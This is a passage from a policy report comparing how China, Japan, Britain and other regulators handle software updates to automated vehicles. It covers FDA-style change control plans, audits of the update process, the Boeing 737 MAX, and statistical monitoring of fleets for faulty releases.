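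|---|---|
| Nothing that affects safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection | File the update with the ministry |
| Performance in one of those areas | File it with evidence from tests, and have the product permit amended if a listed technical parameter changes |
| An automated driving function, from Level 3 upwards | Obtain the ministry's approval |

A correction to street names on the navigation screen belongs in the first group. The 2018 Tesla update that shortened the Model 3's stopping distance would have belonged in the second. A retrained pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi belongs in the third. The same detector in a driver assistance system would not need approval as an automated driving function, because the human driver remains responsible.

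In February 2025 the ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls, issued a joint notice on connected vehicles and over-the-air updates. The notice, which builds on the earlier rules, requires a company to assess what an update will affect and test it adequately before sending it out. If the update corrects a safety defect, the company must also follow the recall procedure, so it cannot present a repair as an ordinary improvement.

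The Chinese division leaves manufacturers less room for interpretation than the UN rules on software updates, under which the manufacturer first decides whether an update affects an approval. A Level 3 car and the software that drives it are both easy to identify. But read literally, the approval requirement covers trivial corrections and urgent repairs as well as major changes. MIIT could make this workable by approving small changes quickly or by interpreting "update" narrowly. There is little public record of how it has treated individual releases.

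### Customers as testers

Chinese carmakers had commonly tested new driver assistance on volunteer owners before releasing it to everyone. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver assistance had been in use, and three people died. Less than three weeks later, MIIT called in car industry representatives. Reuters reported that the ministry told them not to test and improve driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval.

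This limit targets releases such as Tesla's version 10.3, which ordinary owners in the United States tested. Testing with professional drivers would also have exposed other road users to this kind of fault, but in fewer cars and with drivers trained to expect it.

Regulators would have to distinguish such trials from a staged release, in which the first cars to receive an update also produce evidence about it. They could reasonably treat a release as staged if the company had finished its validation and considered the update ready for every customer, because starting with a small group would then be a precaution. The ministry could check this from the date and contents of the company's test reports.

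### Chinese standards and staged permits

Two national standards support these rules. GB 44496, on software updates, is compulsory for new models from January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it requires a company to manage, record and protect its updates. GB/T 44721, a recommended standard published in 2024, sets general technical requirements for automated driving systems, including how they handle traffic, ask a person to take over and reach a safe stop. MIIT planned in 2025 to develop a compulsory safety standard for such systems.

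A compulsory standard would give the ministry a common basis for judging updates, but would not settle how much testing a company must repeat after each one. For now, much of the control comes from permits that widen in stages. Under a pilot scheme that four ministries began in November 2023, a carmaker applies jointly with the company that will operate the cars and the city where they will run. If the car passes tests and a safety assessment, MIIT can grant a conditional product permit, and the car can join a trial on specified roads. The authorities can suspend the trial if problems appear.

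In December 2025 MIIT granted the first two permits for conditional automation (Level 3). One allows a Changan model to drive itself in congestion at up to 50 km/h on certain fast roads in Chongqing. The other allows a model from BAIC's Arcfox brand to do so at up to 80 km/h on certain fast roads in Beijing. Designated companies operate the cars, so private buyers cannot simply switch the system on. The small area and known operators make it practical to follow each software release closely, which would be much harder if millions of people owned such cars.

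### Japan's permission for modifications by software

Japan treats some updates as modifications to the car, much like a garage replacing a part. Since November 2020, an amendment to the Road Transport Vehicle Act has required companies to get special permission to carry out certain modifications by changing a car's software, or to supply such software for others to install. The rule covers both over-the-air updates and software that a workshop loads.

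Japan's law applies to changes that could make the car violate the safety standards if the software were unsuitable. If the test were whether an update does affect an approval, a manufacturer could retrain a detector, find no fault in it and conclude that the approval still holds. Under the Japanese wording, what matters is what could happen if the manufacturer were wrong. A bad detector could clearly make an automated car unsafe, so replacing the detector would seem to need permission, while a new map for the entertainment screen would not. However, a ministerial ordinance defines the covered modifications in more detail, and too little information about individual decisions is public to know where officials place the boundary for retrained networks.

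An applicant must show that it has the ability and organisation to carry out the modification properly, which includes controlling and recording software versions and protecting the update from tampering. It must also show that the modified car will meet the safety standards. The transport ministry gives the permission, and the National Agency for Automobile and Land Transport Technology does the technical examination. The ministry can order the company to correct its procedures and can withdraw the permission.

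Japan's approach combines an audit of the company with a check of the updated car. The audit remains useful for later updates because a company's record-keeping and security should not change with every release, but evidence that the car meets the standards has to cover the new software. Officials can therefore examine a risky change before it reaches customers without repeating the whole assessment of the company. How strict the approach is in practice depends on how much new driving evidence they require.

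The ministry also sets the conditions in which each automated system may operate. Honda's Legend, which in 2021 became the first car with a Level 3 system to go on sale in Japan, could drive itself only in congestion on motorways and similar roads, at up to 50 km/h. To extend the system to other roads with a software update, Honda would need those conditions changed as well as the car.

### The same wider area in three countries

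Suppose a company sells a Level 3 car that drives itself in motorway congestion around one city. An update adds the motorways around a second city, with a new map and a few new settings. The sensors, top speed and detector stay the same:

| | Britain | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The transport secretary, through an agency | MIIT, with the other authorities in the pilot | The transport ministry, after a technical examination |
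| What the company must show | That the car passes the self-driving test in the new area | Tests and a safety assessment for the new roads | That it can manage the update and that the car meets the standards under the new conditions |
| Form of permission | A varied authorisation | A wider permit and approval of the update | New operating conditions and permission for the modification |
| How fast | No authorised cars yet, so no record | Normally 20 working days for the official decision, excluding tests and expert review | Little public record for updates of this kind |

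All three governments would probably review this update in advance, because the new roads lie outside the area they have already considered. The most relevant evidence would be how the car handles features that the first city lacks, such as short slip roads or tunnels. Mileage from the first city would still provide some evidence about the unchanged detector, so repeating every test would be wasteful.

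For a driverless taxi, local approval could take longer than the software assessment. In Japan, the company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which considers a plan naming the route or area and consults the local mayor. In Britain, a taxi-like service would need the local licensing authority's consent, and Chinese cities issue their own permits for driverless trials and services. In 2024, the Japanese government set a target of cutting the time it takes to examine new driverless services from about eleven months to two. Because the target applies to new services, it is only a rough guide to how long approval to expand one would take.

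If the company instead retrained the detector and kept operating only in the first city, the three systems would differ much more. China's rules would require approval because the update changes an automated driving function. Japan's rules would probably require permission because a faulty detector could make the car violate the standards. In Britain, the company would have to ensure that the car still passed the self-driving test, but ministers have yet to decide whether it would need permission first.

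China's limit of 20 working days is about four weeks, not counting testing. A company that replaced its software every six weeks could accept that wait by preparing one release while officials examined another. But four weeks would be far too long for the urgent repair in the earlier example, for which retesting was worthwhile only if it took less than about 21 hours. Unless officials could decide within a day, the company would have to restrict where the cars drove, or switch off the automated system, until they approved the repair.

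## Can audits of the update process and monitoring on the road replace retesting?

An official decision on each release can take weeks, too long for an urgent repair. The main alternative is for the authority to approve the developer's process for making changes and then monitor how the updated cars perform. In *AI Systems Engineering & Lifecycle Management*, the Dutch research institute TNO asks what value a type approval still has after an update changes how a car drives.

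An authority can approve a method by agreeing in advance on particular changes and the tests they must pass, as the FDA does for medical software, or by auditing the company's procedures in general, as the Netherlands proposes for cars.

### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical software also keep retraining their products, for example to read scans more accurately. They must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the product, and may then make the changes listed in the plan without another application.

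FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each change and the performance it should achieve. The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will reduce the risks. The current version (2025) has the same three parts.

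The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, and they must not change the product's intended use. Retraining on more data of the same kind or supporting a new make of scanner can qualify. Changing the plan will generally require a new application.

Some of the details would suit driving software well. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the engineers who train the model. It compares each new version with both the original and the one before it. If it compared each version only with the one before and allowed a decline of up to 2% each time, ten updates could add up to a decline of about 18%.

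A company also cannot keep testing the same change until it passes by luck. If an update misses its pass marks, the company must record the failure and hold the update back. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal product, which the FDA can seize.

The company therefore still retests every version. The plan removes only the wait for an official decision, because the regulator has already agreed to the tests. For a driverless taxi company that needs to release an urgent fix, this could shorten the delay from weeks to the day or so that the simulations take.

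One company has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also had to confirm that it performed no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. A driving regulator would want the same kind of check that an update is no worse for children and wheelchair users.

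*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 medical devices with AI that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers could not identify why so few companies had one. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses this limit in connection with EU plans to adopt the idea.

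The EU's AI Act already contains a similar exception for changes that a company defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the company must define them. The Act leaves approved vehicles largely to vehicle law, so carmakers could not rely on this exception.

### A change plan for a driverless taxi

No vehicle authority has published a plan of this kind for a driving system. For the pedestrian detector in the earlier example, it might look like this:

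| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining the existing network on new recordings from the same city and cameras |
| Changes that need a new application | New sensors, a new network design, a higher top speed, another city |
| Test data | Recordings from streets and days that are not in the training data, held by a separate team |
| Pass marks for the detector | Fewer misses overall, no more misses of children or wheelchair users, and nobody detected too late whom the old release detected in time |
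| Pass marks for the whole car | No new collisions in closed-loop simulation, including scenarios that the authority keeps secret |
| Comparisons | The release that the authority approved and the release now in the cars |
| Delivery | 20 taxis first, with agreed limits for going back to the old release |

Release B misses fewer pedestrians overall than release A, so it meets the first pass mark. Suppose that, of the 80 people it newly misses, it detects 74 a few frames later, in time to stop, but detects the other six too late. Release B would then fail, and the company would have to improve it or apply for a different pass mark. Under UN Regulation 156, the same company could have decided for itself that the update did not affect the approval.

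The FDA's scheme would be harder to apply to driving than to scans, because stored drives are a poor test of a planner, whereas stored scans are a fair test of a new version. The plan would therefore depend on a simulator, which the authority would also have to approve. Driving releases also tend to combine changes to perception, prediction and maps. The combination could cause a fault even if each change were within the plan, so the company would have to test the whole release.

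A plan also would not have prevented Waymo's school-bus fault unless someone had thought to include the case of a long wait behind a stopped bus. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, which is the kind of routine improvement a company would list as permitted.

The United States also has a legal obstacle. The FDA can attach a plan to its approval of a product, but NHTSA does not approve ordinary cars. The closest it could come is to include a plan in the conditions of an exemption like Zoox's.

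### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

On 22 October 2026 the Netherlands made a broader proposal to the UN group on artificial intelligence. Carmakers would run an AI management system alongside their existing systems for managing safety, cyber security and software updates. It would cover how a company handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors models in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the aim is to regulate AI through organisational processes instead of technical requirements, and so avoid special AI tests for each product and re-approval of model updates.

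This would be a considerable change of direction. In 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles held that a new version of AI-based software needs approval if it is relevant to a type approval. The carmakers' association, OICA, agreed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

The Dutch proposal would settle whether a retrained detector needs a new approval, and it would suit companies that cannot list their changes in advance. But an audit of procedures is much weaker evidence about a particular release than a set of pass marks. An auditor could confirm that a company reviews its negative flips without ever seeing the 80 pictures, and two companies with equally good procedures could accept very different numbers of flips.

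Auditors also see only a sample of the releases. If a company misjudged one of the 26 releases covered by a three-year certificate, an auditor who picks five files at random has a 19% chance of picking that release.

Britain's April contribution to the same UN group, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists ways such systems go wrong, including too little independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it, safety processes that decay over time, and poor control of changes. A good auditor could detect the first by looking at who reports to whom. Decay is harder to catch because the procedures on paper stay the same while people stop following them.

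### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest evidence against trusting a manufacturer's own process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of checking a design for certification to the manufacturer's employees. For the MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

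The official investigations found that a change made during development was not properly reviewed. Boeing first allowed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the system would also work at low speed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much work to delegate said they did not.

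An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had never assessed MCAS as one complete function in its submissions to the FAA. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without reproducing the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. A House committee reported in 2020 that, in an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents doing delegated certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

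Monitoring failed as well. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

Regulation 156 raises a similar concern, because there too the manufacturer first decides whether a change matters to the approval. But the comparison is limited, because FAA delegation lets the manufacturer's employees act for the regulator, whereas officials or an outside technical service would audit a carmaker. The FAA had also delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so the MAX shows that delegation can fail disastrously but not how often it does. A car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can also usually stop when something goes wrong.

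Other differences make the case more worrying for cars. A driverless taxi has no pilot on board, while the MAX had two trained ones. In Europe, its crashes might also go without the kind of independent investigation that followed both MAX crashes. Boeing made this change once, before the aircraft entered service, but developers of self-driving software make comparable decisions every few weeks.

### What indicators can reveal

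Safety performance indicators can be lagging, such as crashes, or leading, such as hard braking. *In use monitoring of AVs*, by the British transport research company TRL, recommends using both. Leading indicators produce far more data, but TRL notes that nobody has yet established how they relate to risk, and that this can't be known before deployment. It therefore wants companies to start collecting some of the data as soon as possible.

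Incident reports alone would miss slow changes. *AEGIS*, an article on monitoring medical AI, explains that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a model's gradual decline, because that is not a reportable event. Similarly, a car that follows other vehicles slightly more closely after each update would not trigger a crash report.

The European Commission tested how well different measures separate crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, the time the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed, scored 0.832.

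These scores are good, but the indicator would be useless for raising an alarm about individual moments. If its values follow bell curves of equal width in crashes and in normal driving, then with a score of 0.883, a threshold that flags 5% of normal driving would catch about half the crashes. Over a million miles, divided into tenths of a mile, that threshold would flag about 500,000 harmless stretches and catch one of the two crashes expected at the rate American drivers report.

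The indicators could still be useful when averaged over a fleet, since a shift towards shorter distances might be an early sign of a worse release. The Commission's test does not show this, partly because it used recordings of human drivers, and an automated car that reacts faster than a human could safely follow more closely.

Companies also need to measure the same things in the same way for their results to be comparable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes one proposal for the UN guidance that would refer authorities to existing definitions from SAE International and an industry consortium. This would be quick, but it would leave the choice of measures largely to the industry.

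### How long a fleet takes to reveal a worse release

Suppose release B doubles the rate of some event, and the company knows the old rate from long experience. After the release, it counts the events, k, and calculates how many it would have expected at the old rate over the same miles, E. It then keeps a running score:

S = k × ln 2 − E

The score is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the observed count is if the rate has doubled than if it has not changed. Each event adds 0.69, and uneventful driving slowly lowers the score. The company raises an alarm when the score reaches ln 20, or about 3. If the rate has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the company keeps counting.

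If the rate has doubled, two events happen for every one expected, so the score rises by 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386 on average for each expected event. Because the score rises in jumps, it passes the limit of 3 by about 0.24 on average. The alarm therefore comes when E is about (3 + 0.24)/0.386 = 8.4, after about 17 events.

The table shows the average wait for three fleets. The taxis each drive 1,000 miles a week, and the largest fleet drives as much as Waymo's. The rates are round numbers for illustration:

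| Event | Old rate per million miles | 20 taxis | 500 taxis | 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.01 | 806 years | 32 years | 4 years |
| Injury crash | 1 | 8 years | 17 weeks | 15 days |
| Serious traffic violation | 5 | 19 months | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| Hard braking | 100 | 4 weeks | 28 hours | 4 hours |

Monitoring detects a faulty update sooner in a larger fleet, but about 17 injury crashes happen before the alarm whatever the fleet's size. The update causes about eight of them, and catching the fault before release would have prevented all eight. Monitoring injuries is therefore a poor substitute for any test that can find the same fault in advance.

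Limiting false alarms makes the wait for a true alarm longer. A company that watches 50 indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect two or three false alarms with every harmless release. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it has to limit each indicator's chance to 0.1%. This raises the average number of events before a true alarm from 17 to 37.

Entirely new faults are easier to spot. If release A never drove past a stopped school bus, a single case under release B justifies an investigation. Faster counting would have made little difference to Waymo's school-bus fault, because nearly all the delay came after the first detection.

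### Deciding in advance when to stop

A company under commercial pressure will find reasons to keep a doubtful release on the road, so it should agree on thresholds with the authority before releasing the software. Different thresholds need to trigger different responses. A rise in hard braking could pause the roll-out while engineers look at the recordings. One confirmed case of driving past a stopped school bus could keep the taxis away from schools until someone has found the cause. A rise in injury crashes could return the whole fleet to the previous release.

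Staged release limits the harm in the meantime, but small first stages produce little evidence. In the earlier example, 20 taxis drove release B for a week before the other 480 received it. At the old rate, the company would expect two cases of hard braking that week, or four if the rate had doubled. But the same 20 taxis running release A would also have four or more by chance in about one week in seven. The company could extend the first stage to a month for a new feature, but for an urgent repair it would have to rely mainly on tests done beforehand and on engineers reviewing each odd event.

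If a release proves dangerous, the company or the authority may need to switch it off remotely. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls this remote termination and defines it as disabling the automated features until someone lifts the order. The paper distinguishes it from remote assistance and remote driving, in which the car keeps moving. Britain wants UN members to agree on these categories before considering new requirements.

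Switching off a driverless fleet can also be dangerous, since 500 taxis stopping at once could block ambulances. It would usually be safer to let each car finish its trip and refuse new passengers. An immediate stop makes sense only when driving on is more dangerous, for example if the cars have stopped detecting pedestrians. Whoever can send the shutdown order also needs to secure it against hackers, who could use it to stop a city's traffic.

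*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that monitoring gives little protection if it detects a problem too late, or if the operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. An employee who notices on a Saturday night that cars are braking for no reason should be able to stop the roll-out without waiting for a committee to meet on Monday.

### When the evidence comes from the company

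Almost all of this depends on data that the company collects about itself. If release B doubles the number of near misses but the company records only half of them, the recorded rate stays the same. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a detector that fails to detect a pedestrian will not log a near miss with that pedestrian. The worst detector may therefore log the fewest near misses. The company could guard against this by running a second, independent detector over a random sample of the recordings.

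Companies also have reasons to present their data favourably, as Cruise's false crash report showed. The manufacturer writes the reports under both UN Regulation 185 and the American crash-reporting order. Outside records, such as the footage from Austin's school buses, can correct a company's account, but regulators cannot count on having them.

Inspection bodies argue for a larger role for themselves. *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023), by IAMTS and CITA, two associations of testing and inspection organisations, starts from the premise that nobody can prove statistically before launch that automated vehicles are safe. It calls for independent checks throughout the vehicle's life and for access to the vehicle's data. Members of both associations would earn money from such checks. A yearly inspection could find a misaligned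 camera or a worn brake, but a car updated every six weeks would run eight or nine releases between visits, so most software faults would appear and disappear between inspections.

The EU-funded CERTAIN project is trying to fill that gap with continuous monitoring. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes in-service safety assessment as still conceptual and today's periodic inspections as not designed for such complex systems. The project has drawn up requirements for a monitoring and reporting system, using information from manufacturers, approval authorities and earlier EU research. In April 2026 it was still preparing its report on governance and on how to connect the system with periodic inspections. That report matters more than the technology because it could settle who sees the raw data and who may act on them.

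ETSC has called for aviation-style crash investigations. It notes that if a serious crash happened in a country that recognises the Dutch approval of Tesla's system, it is unclear whether other countries would be alerted or how they would learn the findings. An independent investigator could compare the company's earlier reports with the car's recordings, and carmakers could learn from one another's faults. But aviation investigators usually start after an accident or serious incident. Investigators of car software that changes every few weeks would also need to look into patterns of near misses, such as repeated failures to stop for school buses.

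European authorities could share such information through DETA, a UN database they already use to exchange approval documents. The group that runs it has invited ideas for new uses, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the UN rules on cyber security, an authority must upload information to DETA at least 14 days before it first approves a vehicle, so that other authorities can comment. Authorities could comment on a carmaker's change plan in the same way, and add reports from their own roads after each release.

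The authority could also repeat some of the company's tests. It might pick one release a year at random, rerun the company's scenarios along with some secret ones, and compare its results with the company's. At eight or nine releases a year, the company would have to prepare every release as if it might be chosen, but the authority would need to fully retest only one. The retest could run while the release was already in use, so it would not delay an urgent repair.
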